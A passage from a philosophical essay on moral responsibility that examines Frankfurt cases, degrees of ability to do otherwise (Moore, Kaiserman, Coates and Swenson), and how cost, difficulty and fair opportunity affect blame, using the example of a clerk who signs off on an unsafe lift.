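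Fischer answers the first half of the dilemma without assuming at the outset that Jones is responsible in a deterministic world. According to Cohen in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, Fischer tries to show that if determinism rules out responsibility, it doesn't do so by ruling out alternatives. The idle device also makes Jones's act unavoidable, but Fischer holds that something with no causal influence on Jones can't affect his responsibility. *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012) replies that the dilemma still succeeds. Fischer's argument seems weakest in assuming that only actual causes can matter, since anyone who accepts the principle of alternative possibilities already thinks that what a person could have done matters too.

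Others answer the second half by trying to remove Jones's alternatives without determining his decision. In Pereboom's example, Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He is so inclined to claim it that he could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. Nothing determines whether one will, and he might cheat even if one does. A neuroscientist has fitted a device that will make Joe choose to cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and he cheats on his own. Joe could have thought of a moral reason, but that would not have cleared him, because he could still have gone on to cheat. By Pereboom's standard he therefore had no robust alternative, although nothing determined his choice. Critics have disputed this case too, but it answers the dilemma better than just insisting that Jones is to blame.

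David Hunt's version uses no sign. Every path in Jones's brain that could lead to a different decision is blocked, but the process that leads to his actual decision never touches the barriers. Critics ask how this differs from a brain whose structure determines the decision. If it doesn't differ, the first half of the dilemma applies to Hunt's version too.

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it needs to prove. In *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, a paper in a student journal, Loutensock objects that Ginet makes Jones's responsibility depend on whether Jones could have prevented the sign, when the dispute is about whether responsibility depends on any such ability. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish Frankfurt's conclusion. He still needs a case in which libertarians too would hold Jones responsible.

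Widerker eventually changed sides, largely because, according to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015), he came to believe that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without doing anything to bring it about, which was Frankfurt's original point. He remained a libertarian, so in *A defense of Frankfurt-friendly libertarianism* he has to explain why determinism would excuse people if unavoidability by itself doesn't. By contrast, a compatibilist writes in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change anyone's mind about the principle. So a person's view of determinism doesn't settle what she should think of Frankfurt.

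Widerker's earlier question, what the clerk with the device should have done, doesn't depend on how the device works. *The W-defense* (2010) explains that this question is meant to protect a version of the principle limited to blame, even if Frankfurt cases are coherent. The clerk could not have refused, so we can't say that she should have. A follower of Frankfurt can answer that she should have cared about the passengers, and that we blame her because she signed without caring. But if the device guarantees her decision, it may be unclear how much she could have done about her lack of concern either.

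### One occasion in a lifetime

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, agrees that the principle is implausible as Frankfurt states it, and gives a reason that doesn't involve devices. An ambulance driver who has knowingly impaired his memory with methamphetamine goes to the wrong address, and a patient dies. By then he could not have remembered the right address, but he is still responsible for failing to go there. Van Inwagen defends a weaker thesis instead: a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if there has been *some* occasion on which she was able to act otherwise than she did. His argument has three premises:

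1. If a state of affairs is someone's fault, there is something that she did not do and should have done.
2. If she should have done A rather than B, then "You should do A" would have been the right answer had she asked which to do.
3. "You should do A" is the right answer only if she is able to do A.

So if anything is ever a person's fault, she must have been able to act otherwise at some point. In support of the third premise, van Inwagen imagines a man with a couple of hundred dollars who asks where to take a friend to dinner that night. Someone who recommends a restaurant in Paris, while conceding that the man can't get there, hasn't given him advice.

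He then tests this premise on a Frankfurt case. Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat, but spends a week with the President instead and leaves it to starve. If he had decided to stay, a neurosurgeon called Nellie would have reversed his decision. Van Inwagen thinks that an adviser who knew about Nellie could not rightly have told Henry to stay at home and feed the cat. This seems correct, but Nellie steps in only after Henry has decided. He could still have *decided* to stay, and an adviser could rightly have told him to. If he had made that decision, it would be hard to blame him for what happened to the cat. Henry therefore has an alternative that Frankfurt's Jones lacks.

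The best test of van Inwagen's thesis is a person who has never had an alternative. Black could watch over Henry from birth, ready to correct any decision Black dislikes, but never have to. The thesis implies that nothing Henry does is his fault, however cruel he is and however freely he seems to act. Followers of Frankfurt will find that incredible. Van Inwagen can reply that they must then say what Henry should have done, or explain how something can be a person's fault when there is nothing she should have done differently. I find the argument strongest here, although nobody is likely to meet such a situation.

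### What an agent could have avoided

Swenson uses the distinction between degree and scope to try to keep both Frankfurt's verdict and a requirement of alternatives. He defends the Difference Making Requirement: an agent is responsible for something only if she could have acted in such a way that it would not, or at least might not, have happened. Being able to do something different is therefore not enough. John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. Unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached her. He could have tried, but he couldn't have saved her, so he doesn't seem responsible for her death. Jane behaves the same way on a beach without sharks, and she is responsible for the child's death. Swenson thinks the two still deserve the same amount of blame.

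Swenson treats Frankfurt's case in the same way. Jones isn't responsible for voting as Black wished, because he couldn't have avoided it, but he could have avoided voting that way *on his own*, and for this he is as blameworthy as he would have been without Black. Swenson thinks Frankfurt's readers correctly see that Black's presence doesn't make Jones less blameworthy, but wrongly assume that it can't affect what Jones is to blame for. Being to blame for fewer things need not mean deserving less blame. If Jones deserves ten units of blame for his whole course of action, there may be several acceptable ways to divide them among its parts.

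Suppose that, unknown to the clerk, a colleague was ready to sign the form if she refused. On Swenson's view, she is responsible for causing the form to go through but not for the fact that it went through, and she is no less blameworthy than if the colleague had been on holiday. This seems sensible, but it is less convincing for the clerk with the device, because it relies on the flicker that Fischer dismissed. Her only way to avoid signing on her own was to have the device take over. Swenson needs that flicker because he thinks a person can't be responsible to any degree without being responsible for something. Zimmerman's view seems to allow responsibility without an object, which would leave the clerk fully blameworthy but not for anything in particular.

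The claim that blame requires an alternative looks more plausible for omissions. In van Inwagen's example, Bob sees a man being beaten outside his house and decides not to call the police, unaware that every phone in the city is dead. Bob may be to blame for not trying to call, but it seems wrong to blame him for not calling. Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that people are responsible for failing to act only if they could have acted, but can be responsible for acting even if they couldn't have refrained. They later withdrew this claim. A lazy lifeguard who never thinks of saving a swimmer seems responsible for not saving him, even if a hidden phobia would have paralysed the lifeguard as soon as he thought of it.

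### Blame without praise

Even if blame requires an alternative, praise may not. Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if she was determined to do it, whereas someone who does wrong is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. The usual example is Martin Luther, who supposedly refused to recant with the words "Here I stand. I can do no other". People tend to admire him more for this. A critic can reply that admiring his character differs from giving him credit for the act, or that he deserves credit because his own earlier choices formed that character.

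Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends a more limited version, arguing that moral norms can forbid us even to treat certain acts as options. A decent person offered money to torture someone doesn't weigh the offer against the alternatives. If Wolf or Mayr is right, a lack of alternatives can excuse a wrongdoer without making a person who does right less praiseworthy, and any rule linking responsibility to the number of options would have to treat praise and blame separately.

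### Consequences for scaling blame

If Frankfurt is right, the clerk with the idle device has one option and deserves full blame. Removing the device would give her a second option without making her more blameworthy, so the counting claim fails at the step where it looked strongest. The threshold claim fails too, and the best-alternative claim has trouble explaining how she can be blameworthy when she has no alternative to assess. Alex Kaiserman uses Frankfurt cases similarly against the view that responsibility varies with how able a person was to do otherwise. But the device is hidden from her, so the case shows only that alternatives don't matter when their absence makes no difference to her thinking. An alternative she knows about can affect what her act reveals. Signing when she knows a short phone call would prevent the harm may show more indifference than signing when she believes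 she would lose her job if she refused.

If Frankfurt is wrong, the counting claim gains little support. "Ought implies can" requires that the clerk could have refrained, and one way of refusing meets that condition as fully as eleven would. The fairness argument requires that signing was avoidable, and van Inwagen's thesis requires only that she could have done otherwise on at least one occasion in her life. On Swenson's view, further alternatives might add to the things she could have prevented, but they would not make her more blameworthy. Each of these arguments supports a threshold, and Widerker's question suggests that meeting it depends on the quality of the alternative. If the clerk asks what she should have done, one satisfactory answer is enough. "Make the phone call" is easier to defend than "lose your job", and having ten other numbers to call would not make it any easier to defend.

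## Degrees of ability to do otherwise

Two people who both had an alternative can differ in how able they were to take it. In the English case *R v. Campbell*, a man killed a hitchhiker, and it emerged on appeal that epileptic seizures had damaged his frontal lobes, leaving him much less able to control his emotions or to grasp what his actions meant. He seems to deserve some blame, but less than someone without that damage. Lawyers have long disagreed about such people. In the seventeenth century, Matthew Hale held in England that partial insanity excused no one, while George Mackenzie argued in Scotland that it should reduce the punishment in proportion. In 1867 a Scottish judge invited a jury to convict a disturbed man of culpable homicide instead of murder, and in 1957 English law made diminished responsibility a partial defence to murder.

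Some philosophers explain these judgements by saying that responsibility comes in degrees because ability does. In Tiffany's formula, someone less able to do otherwise would have a lower R (responsibility). "She had more choice" could then mean that she could more easily have done something else, however many options she had, but it is hard to say what "more easily" means.

### Receptivity and reactivity

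Many of these philosophers build on reasons-responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza (2012) set out the best-known account in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998. They apply the idea to the process that produced the act, which they call a mechanism. The clerk's own deliberation is one mechanism, and an urge planted by a hypnotist would be another. They hold that a person is responsible only if she acted on a mechanism that was her own and "moderately reasons-responsive", which requires both receptivity and reactivity.

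Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require it to follow a pattern that an outsider who knew the agent's values and beliefs could understand, and the agent must recognise some moral reasons. Suppose Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but sees no such reason in a price of $1,001 or $5,000. He has recognised one reason without grasping its significance, so he isn't receptive enough.

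Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises, and Fischer and Ravizza require far less of it than of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. An agent is reactive enough if, with the same mechanism operating, she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Alfred Mele objects that this makes an extreme agoraphobic responsible for staying at home if some emergency would get him out of the house. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring a reaction in more than one situation.

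Because the mechanism stays fixed, Frankfurt's Jones can be responsible even though he has no alternative. If the device in his brain had switched on, it would have replaced his deliberation with a different mechanism, so what he would have done then does not affect whether he is responsible.

### The nearest situation in which the agent does better

Fischer and Ravizza use these conditions as a threshold, and *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) turns them into a scale. Suppose your friend Marcia promises to collect you from the airport but doesn't come because she is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. On a later trip, Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Thomas seems more blameworthy, though both meet the threshold. Even Marcia would have left her apartment if it had caught fire, or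 if someone had credibly offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour.

Coates and Swenson explain the difference with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Two worlds are close if the differences between them are few and minor. An extra blade of grass on a lawn, for example, counts far less than a brief failure of gravity. They look at the nearest world in which the same mechanism responds to sufficient reason by doing otherwise. The closer that world is, the more reactive, and so the more responsible, the person is. Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something else had been on television, whereas only something like a fire or a large sum of money would have moved Marcia.

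They grade receptivity separately. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Either would have refrained if they had noticed the security cameras, and they could easily have noticed them, so the two are about equally reactive. But a normal 14-year-old recognises a narrower range of moral reasons than an adult and applies them less consistently, and Coates and Swenson think this makes Alexandra less responsible. (They add that teenagers also tend to be less reactive, because they find it harder to control their impulses.)

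One objection is that bigots would then be blamed too little, because they don't recognise the reasons for treating everyone as equals. Coates and Swenson answer that a person who made himself less receptive to those reasons, by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts, remains responsible for the result. If his upbringing and culture made him less receptive instead, they accept that he is somewhat less responsible. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was blameworthy, but less so than a racist today.

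On this scale, ten more ways of refusing don't increase the clerk's ability to do otherwise unless one is easier for her to act on than the first. The anonymous phone line might be easier, since someone too timid to face her manager could perhaps make a call. Only the nearest success matters, much as only the best option matters on the best-alternative claim.

### Stronger desires and firmer intentions

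The legal philosopher Michael Moore, in his book *Mechanical Choices*, grades ability by what would have had to change inside the agent for her to act otherwise. He thinks that someone who does what she most wants to do has no excuse. Moore defines what she most wants as the desire that would have prevailed if she had noticed the conflict among her desires and formed an intention to settle it. The clerk in the original story signs because she wants to get home, so Moore would not excuse her, however many ways of refusing she had.

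Moore thinks questions about ability arise only when people fail to do what they most want. Suppose a weak-willed clerk most wants to refuse to sign a document but signs it anyway. Either she never chooses to refuse, or she chooses to refuse but doesn't follow through. In either case, Moore excuses her only if she couldn't have done better.

He takes "she could have" to mean that she would have if some condition had been different, and the context settles which condition. A coach who tells a runner that he could have won may mean that he would have won if he had trained harder, or if he had slept more. Moore looks for a condition between two extremes. If we hold fixed everything that caused the clerk to sign, and determinism is true, she could not have refused, and nobody could ever have done otherwise. If we allow any change we like, hardly anyone has an excuse, because most people would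 refrain from a crime with a policeman at their elbow. He settles on two tests:

- She could have chosen to refuse if she would have chosen to, had she wanted to badly enough.
- She could have refused if she would have done so, had she intended to with the minimal firmness that morality requires of a person of her type.

Moore calls this firmness "stickiness". A dieter whose intentions don't stick may decide against cake, then change his mind a minute later and eat it. This is a failing in most adults, but a small child or someone whose drink was spiked isn't at fault for it. That is why the test refers to the type of person.

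Both tests allow for degrees of ability. The stronger the desire she would have needed in order to choose to refuse, and the more firmly she would have had to hold to that choice to carry it out, the less able she was to do otherwise and the less responsible she is. If no desire would have been strong enough, she couldn't have chosen otherwise at all. Moore admits that any line between "can't" and "won't" on this scale is partly arbitrary, and says the law draws one because its remedies are all-or-nothing, while ability is continuous.

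In *Mechanical Choices*, a response to Moore's book, List (2023) agrees with Moore that morality and law presuppose rational agents who make choices, but rejects his conditional reading of "could have done otherwise".

### Distance or share

The amount of extra desire a person needed to do otherwise can differ from the distance to the nearest world in which she does otherwise, though Moore sometimes writes as if they were the same. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman shows this with an example. Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake. Unknown to him, Becky has poisoned it, and she came very close to confessing. If she had confessed, he would have left the cake alone, so a world in which he abstains is very close. But Becky's near-confession can't make him more responsible for breaking his diet, and it doesn't affect how strong a desire he would have needed to keep to it.

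Coates and Swenson face a similar difficulty. If Marcia's kitchen had very nearly caught fire that afternoon, a world in which she gets off the couch would have been much closer, but she would have been no more blameworthy for staying on it. However, they set aside facts that are causally isolated from the act, and the near-fire may be one of those.

Plain distance also gives the wrong result for callous people. If the clerk cares so little about the passengers that she would choose to refuse only in some very remote situation, the distance to her refusal is large. She then seems less able to refuse, and so less responsible, although she is unwilling rather than unable. Kaiserman's remedy, which he also suggests for Coates and Swenson, is to compare two distances. The first, C, is the distance to the nearest situation in which she chooses to refuse, and the second, S, is the distance to the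 nearest one in which she chooses to refuse and does. S can't be smaller than C, because every situation in which she chooses to refuse and does is also one in which she chooses to refuse.

He defines her degree of freedom as S/C, and says that it equals 1 if she would have refused had she chosen to, and falls towards 0 as success gets more remote. This ratio is inverted, because S/C rises as success gets more remote. If C is 2 and S is 8, for example, S/C is 4. C/S behaves as he describes, and is 0.25 in this example. For the callous clerk, C and S are both large but equal, so C/S is 1, and her callousness doesn't count as inability. However, the ratio requires numerical distances, and from judgements of similarity we can usually tell only which of two worlds is closer.

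Another way to grade ability is by the share of nearby situations in which the agent succeeds. If the clerk chooses to refuse in a hundred equally close situations and actually refuses in ninety, her score is 0.9. A clerk who would lose her nerve in the nearest situation but keep it in most of the others scores high on this measure, even though she scores low by distance.

We measure the share by counting situations rather than options. A timid clerk with eleven ways of refusing might refuse in only ten situations out of a hundred, while a bolder clerk with one way might refuse in ninety-five. More options raise the share only if some would work when others fail, as when someone who finds herself unable to speak at a staff meeting could still write a letter. Deciding what counts as a single situation is also as hard as deciding what counts as a single option, so the share has no definite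 value until we decide how much weight to give each situation.

### Causes that stay idle

Kaiserman's main objection to Moore adapts Frankfurt's case. In the first version, Alan most wants to keep to his diet but chooses to eat the cake. A slightly stronger desire to abstain would have stopped him, so we can assume he is highly responsible. The second version adds a neuroscientist who will make him choose the cake if she detects a strong desire to abstain. She detects none and does nothing. In this version, no desire, however strong, would have led Alan to choose otherwise, so by Moore's test he couldn't have done so. Yet the neuroscientist did not influence what he did, and it seems absurd that her presence should excuse him.

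The objection also works in reverse. Suppose a serious compulsive disorder makes Alan eat the cake, so he is only slightly responsible. A kindly neuroscientist is ready to cure him as soon as she detects a strong desire to abstain, but again she detects none. With her there, a strong enough desire would have led Alan to abstain, so by Moore's test he was much more able to choose otherwise than he would have been without her. But he acted from the same compulsion either way, and her presence seems to make him no more responsible.

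Moore considers a repair based on work by the philosophers David Lewis and Kadri Vihvelin. When we ask what Alan would have done with a stronger desire to abstain, we hold fixed his intrinsic properties, which are roughly what he is like in himself. This rules out interference by either neuroscientist, since each would have had to change Alan's brain. Kaiserman therefore puts the back-up inside Alan, as a severe compulsive disorder that lies dormant while he eats the cake for ordinary reasons. If he had badly wanted to abstain, the disorder would have become active and made him eat. The disorder is one of his intrinsic properties, so the repair can't rule it out. Kaiserman still thinks Alan is fully responsible, because the disorder had no effect on what he did.

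He believes that such cases can refute any account of this kind, and gives a recipe for producing them:

1. Ask the account's defender to describe someone, A, who isn't responsible for an act because she couldn't have done otherwise, in whatever sense of "could" the defender prefers.
2. Ask for someone else, B, who is responsible for a similar act.
3. Change A's story so that a process just like the one that moved B produces her act first, and whatever originally moved her never gets the chance.

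A now seems as responsible as B, although in the defender's sense she still couldn't have done otherwise.

A defender of Moore can borrow an answer from Coates and Swenson, who say that an idle neuroscientist doesn't affect responsibility because only the causal chain that led to the act matters. The defender could then ask how much stronger Alan's desire would have had to be for the process that actually moved him to end differently. The neuroscientists and the dormant disorder are not part of that process, so this version of Moore's question gives the right result in all three cases.

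Kaiserman anticipates this move and objects that it builds causal facts into the meaning of "could have done otherwise", when his side holds that those facts make people responsible. The objection has force, because Alan's real alternatives no longer matter. But the account still depends on how the actual process would have responded to a stronger desire. That is a question about situations that didn't happen, so ability remains part of the account.

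On this answer, how responsible Marcia is also depends a good deal on how we describe the process. Coates and Swenson hold fixed her *depressed* deliberation. If they held fixed only her deliberation, situations in which she felt better would count too, and she might be almost as responsible as Thomas.

### Responsibility as a share of the causes

On Kaiserman's own account, an agent's degree of responsibility depends on what moved her to act, not on what she could have done instead. Events jointly cause an effect if together they are sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller selection of them would be. An event therefore either is a cause or isn't, but it can contribute more or less, just as two people can co-write a book that one of them mostly wrote. A person's degree of responsibility, R, is the share contributed by causes of the right kind. If reasons contributed 60 per cent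 to Alan's eating the cake and a compulsion contributed 40 per cent, his R would be 0.6. If the act has more than one sufficient set of causes, R is the largest such share in any of them.

To say which causes are of the right kind, Kaiserman draws on the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Alan and Betty each eat a slice of cake because they want cake. Alan would have left his if he had found out it was poisoned. Betty would have eaten hers even then, because she can't connect her reasons about food with her other reasons. She seems less responsible than Alan, although they acted for the same reason. Sartorio solves this by treating absences as causes. The absence of poison helped cause Alan to eat the cake but played no part in Betty's eating it. According to Franklin's (2016) review of her book *Causation and Free Will*, Sartorio defines an agent as sensitive to reasons when the agent acts because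 a wide enough range of sufficient reasons to refrain is absent, and perhaps also because there are reasons in favour.

Kaiserman accordingly holds that a person's degree of responsibility for an act is the share of its causation that came from reasons for it and absences of reasons against it. He thinks the relevant reasons are probably those that fit the person's own values and evidence, so a ruthless person can be fully responsible even if moral reasons don't move him. On this view, extra ways of refusing change the clerk's degree of responsibility only if they change what moves her to sign.

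Kaiserman applies the account to addiction. Some addicts take a drug entirely because they have reasons to, such as relief from withdrawal, and lack strong enough reasons not to. He holds them fully responsible, even if they couldn't have abstained. In other people, a craving or a cue in their surroundings triggers the behaviour and bypasses their reasons, so it may not even be intentional. He expects most addicts to fall somewhere in between.

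If an addict resolves to stop taking a drug and then gives in, Moore would ask what she would have done if her resolution had been as firm as morality requires. Kaiserman objects that whether she is responsible for taking the drug shouldn't depend on whether taking it is wrong, particularly since Moore has argued that drug-taking is often permissible. A defender can drop the mention of morality, because the graded version depends only on how firm her resolution would have had to be for her to resist.

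Moore has more trouble with an addict who sees the conflict, settles it in favour of the drug and takes it. By his definition, she has acted on her strongest desire, so she is fully responsible. But many addicts crave a drug while knowing it will give them no pleasure, and Kaiserman thinks such a craving gives them a desire to take it but no reason to. He holds them less than fully responsible, which seems right. A defender of Moore could count only desires that fit what the person values, but that would bring the view much closer to Kaiserman's.

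Kaiserman's other example is a child who turns down one marshmallow now to get two later, which is what she most wants. Moore would hold her fully responsible for her choice. But suppose she would have given in at a different time of day, with a distraction in the room, or if the marshmallow had been another colour. These factors aren't reasons, and if such things helped cause her choice, Kaiserman gives her only partial credit.

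A defender of Moore can reply that they are background conditions, not causes. Kaiserman agrees that his account needs a line between the two, and where he draws it greatly affects how responsible people are on his account. An adult who turns down a bribe might have taken it if she had been running a high fever. If her good health counts as a cause alongside her reasons, hardly anyone is ever fully responsible. The defender could also extend Moore's measure to successes by asking how much weaker the child's intention could have been before she gave in.

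In discussing addiction, Kaiserman says that someone who takes a drug to avoid harm is less blameworthy than someone who takes it for pleasure, though he thinks the two can be equally responsible. The first person's act is less wrong because the reasons against it are weaker on balance. Likewise, the reasons against signing are stronger on balance when the clerk could make an anonymous call than when refusing would mean losing her job. Signing when she could make the call could therefore be a worse wrong, with a higher W, even if the same indifference produced it and R stayed the same. So a person could accept the actual-causes claim about responsibility and still think that a better alternative makes the clerk more blameworthy.

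### Whether absences can be causes

Moore can't accept this account as it stands, because he denies that absences can be causes. He defends that denial against Jonathan Schaffer in *Four Friendly Critics* (2012). Kaiserman could perhaps say instead that absences help explain acts without causing them.

The philosopher Randolph Clarke raises a more serious problem. On some common accounts, an absence causes something only if the missing thing would have prevented it. Suppose that, if Alan had learned of poison in the cake, a neuroscientist would have stepped in and made him choose to eat it anyway. Then the discovery would not have prevented his choice, so the absence of poison does not count as a cause of it. By Kaiserman's measure, Alan's responsibility would fall because of a neuroscientist who never intervenes, which is the result Kaiserman objected to in Moore.

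Sartorio replies with the example of a driver who moves off when the light turns green. He responds to the light and to the absence of sirens and of cars about to run the red light. He would still respond to all of these if a neuroscientist stood ready to make him move off if he didn't do so himself. Sartorio suggests that this may be because he has dispositions to respond to such things with or without the neuroscientist. The example is convincing, but a disposition concerns what he would do in other circumstances, so the explanation seems to depend on ability after all. Sartorio accepts that it may, but holds that ability matters only because it helps determine what actually caused the act.

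Franklin finds a further tension in Sartorio's view. Sartorio argues that switching a train to another track doesn't cause it to arrive at a station if both tracks lead there. But in a Frankfurt case the agent's own reasons and the neuroscientist lead to the same choice, so his reasons might seem to affect only how the choice comes about. Sartorio answers that a cause must make a contribution that its absence wouldn't have made. The absence of the agent's reasons would have threatened the choice, and the neuroscientist would have had to intervene to secure it, so that absence wouldn't have caused the choice. Franklin replies that the absence would have caused the choice by triggering the neuroscientist, much as lighting a fuse causes an explosion by setting off a bomb.

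Clarke also argues that an ability can matter to blameworthiness without being among the causes of what the agent does. A negligent person may be able to notice a reason and act on it, yet fail to notice it, so neither the reason nor her unused ability helps cause what she does. Sartorio considers someone who steps on your foot without seeing it. If he would have done so despite a flashing sign and your shouts, she doubts that he was able to notice your foot. If he was able to, some such warning would have stopped him, and the absence of that warning is among the causes of his step.

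## Costly, difficult and unacceptable options

A bank cashier opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her. She would say afterwards that she had no choice, and few people would blame her. She could have refused politely or rudely, thrown away the key or run for the door, but the robber would have shot her in each case. Giving her ten more options that would also get her shot wouldn't make her blameworthy, but giving her a hidden button that locked the safe and protected everyone in the bank might. Cases like hers can still seem to show that blameworthiness depends on the number of options, because "no choice" sounds like a claim about number.

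Unlike a chained person, who can't leave, a threatened person can refuse. Whether we should expect her to refuse depends on how much refusing would harm her and on what would happen to others if she gave in. Some philosophers have nonetheless treated threats as if they removed options altogether. In a 1930 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick put being forced at gunpoint alongside being locked up or chained.

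### Effort and sacrifice

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that a person's blameworthiness can depend partly on how difficult the right act would have been and how much she would have had to sacrifice. An act can be difficult without requiring sacrifice, or require sacrifice without being difficult. A clerk with a severe stammer might need great effort to ring the safety inspector, although she would sacrifice nothing by doing so. Another clerk could refuse to sign with a shake of the head, but lose her livelihood. On Nelkin's view, either difficulty or sacrifice can make signing less blameworthy and refusing more praiseworthy.

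Nelkin thinks existing theories of responsibility need an extra dimension to account for difficulty. She argues, against Coates and Swenson, that even a fine-grained scale of reasons-responsiveness leaves it out. For example, two clerks might each refuse in ninety out of a hundred nearby situations, but one of them might have to fight down panic every time.

Judging how much praise a person deserves requires distinguishing the effort she makes from the effort she needs to make. On Kelly Sorensen's model, the effort she makes adds to the moral worth of a good act, while the effort she needs to make subtracts from it. *The Relationship Between Effort and Moral Worth* (2014) accepts much of this but objects that, on the model, even unnecessary effort adds moral worth. A clerk who walks forty miles to warn the inspector deserves no extra praise for the walk if she had a working telephone on her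 desk.

Sacrifice seems to affect how much praise someone deserves, even when attitudes are the same. Miller, in *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, discusses Desmond Doss, an American army medic who refused to carry a gun and is credited with saving seventy-five men in one day during the Battle of Okinawa. Miller imagines a second Doss with exactly the same attitudes, who breaks his leg on the way up the cliff and spends the battle in his tent. The real Doss seems more praiseworthy, and Miller thinks his effort or sacrifice must explain why.

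If Miller is right, praise depends partly on the sacrifices a person actually made. Blame can't work in quite the same way, because the clerk who signs hasn't made the sacrifice that might reduce her blame. She would have had to make it only if she had refused, so it is a feature of her alternative, as the best-alternative claim requires.

### What a cost shows about the agent

Costs might reduce blame because they affect what an act shows about the person. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, argues that difficulty reduces blame only to the extent that it weakens the evidence that someone cared too little. If you miss a friend's piano recital because of a massive snowstorm, you may still care enough about the friend, but that is harder to believe if you miss it on a mild evening when the trains are running.

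This would explain why only the easiest adequate alternative matters. Passing up a short phone call shows that the clerk cares very little about the passengers, whereas many decent people would be unwilling to lose their job. Passing up ten options that would each mean losing the job would reveal no more about how much the clerk cares than passing up one.

Hartford also describes cases in which the prospect of a large sacrifice excuses very little. In the film *Force Majeure*, Tomas runs from an approaching avalanche and leaves his wife and two children behind. His wife resents him for it, with some justification, although staying might have killed him. She would have no such complaint against a waiter who ran. The waiter faces the same danger and has much the same alternatives, but a father owes his family more than a waiter owes his customers. So the prospect of the same sacrifice may excuse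 one person but not another, even when their options are identical.

Difficulty also doesn't excuse someone when it comes from the attitude that people object to. Someone might find it exhausting to attend a friend's recital because supporting her friends bores her. Likewise, the clerk may find it tiresome to stay late and argue about brakes because she doesn't care who uses the lift. In other cases, difficulty can make someone more blameworthy, as when a woman who hates driving drives across half the country to cheat on her husband.

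Philosophers disagree about whether cost matters in itself or only as evidence of concern. Hartford quotes Nelkin's remark that a person could in principle do an easy act and a hard one with the same high degree of concern, and so deserve the same praise for both. The difficulty of the hard act would then matter only as evidence of that concern. The clerk in version 2 is a useful test because we know her motive. She signs to get home, and the threat of dismissal plays no part. If cost matters only as evidence of concern, the threat gives her no excuse, because we already know that she is indifferent. If cost matters in itself, the sacrifice that refusing would have required should count somewhat in her favor, even though she never considered it. The first view seems better, though an observer who didn't know her motive would have good reason to be lenient.

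### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, hold that a person is responsible for a wrong only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. This requires suitable circumstances and the capacities to recognise reasons and act on them. Circumstances can deprive someone of a fair opportunity even when her capacities are intact. Their example is a person who drives the getaway car in a robbery because somebody has threatened to hurt a loved one. Natural forces can have a similar effect, as in Aristotle's story of a captain who throws valuable cargo overboard in a storm.

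If the threatened evil is worse than the wrong, giving in is justified and needs no excuse. If it is substantial but smaller than the wrong, giving in is still wrong, but the person has an excuse when the threat was more than she could or should have been expected to resist. Losing a job is a smaller evil than a lift falling with people inside it, so the clerk in version 2 has no justification. She may have a partial excuse, since Brink and Nelkin treat how hard a choice is as a matter of degree. The ten extra refusals in version 4 don't change how hard her choice is, but the anonymous call in version 3 makes it easy.

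The capacities a person needs may also vary with her circumstances. Adolescents are plausibly worse than adults at resisting peer pressure, so the same pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult.

Brink and Nelkin accept that a fair opportunity requires being able to do otherwise. By this they mean that the person has the general ability to do otherwise and that nothing impairs it in a relevant way when she acts. They think people in Frankfurt cases usually meet this condition, though they admit that such people can't do otherwise in another sense. The clerk with the idle device could therefore have had a fair opportunity to avoid signing, even though she had no alternative by the stricter definition used here.

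The view needs a further condition about motive. If the threat of dismissal reduces the clerk's opportunity whether or not it moves her, the indifferent clerk gets the same partial excuse as a frightened one, which seems too generous. Brink and Nelkin describe duress as *leading* a person into wrongdoing, so they could reasonably require that the threat help explain why she gave in. Blame would then depend on what moved her as well as on her opportunity.

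In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) argues that Brink's later version of the theory has a different problem, which is that it can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters. For example, a clerk might sincerely think that signing for missed tests is a harmless formality, though she could easily phone the inspector. She seems less culpable than a colleague who knows better, although both appear to have had the same opportunity to avoid the wrong.

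### Why it matters to have a choice

Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, observes that whether something resulted from a person's choice can affect both our moral appraisal of her and what she and others are entitled to afterwards. His account of the second effect starts from the value of having a choice. People usually get outcomes they like better when those depend on their choices. A gift also means more if the giver picked it, and it can be insulting to be denied choices that other adults are trusted to make.

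On one account, people who give someone a good enough choice may be able to let her bear the results without treating her unfairly. What they did to provide the choice matters more than her act of choosing. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* opens with someone rushing to meet a deadline when a dialog box demands that she install an update. She clicks "Agree" without reading the terms. She made a choice, but the conditions may not have been good enough for anyone to hold her to those terms.

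By this standard, a company that sets up a reliable anonymous line has helped its clerks, and a clerk it disciplines for signing has less reason to complain. A company that offers eleven options that would all get a clerk dismissed has done almost nothing for her. The number of options can still matter, because a wider range of good options may make a choice more valuable. But what the clerk can complain about is a separate question from how blameworthy she is.

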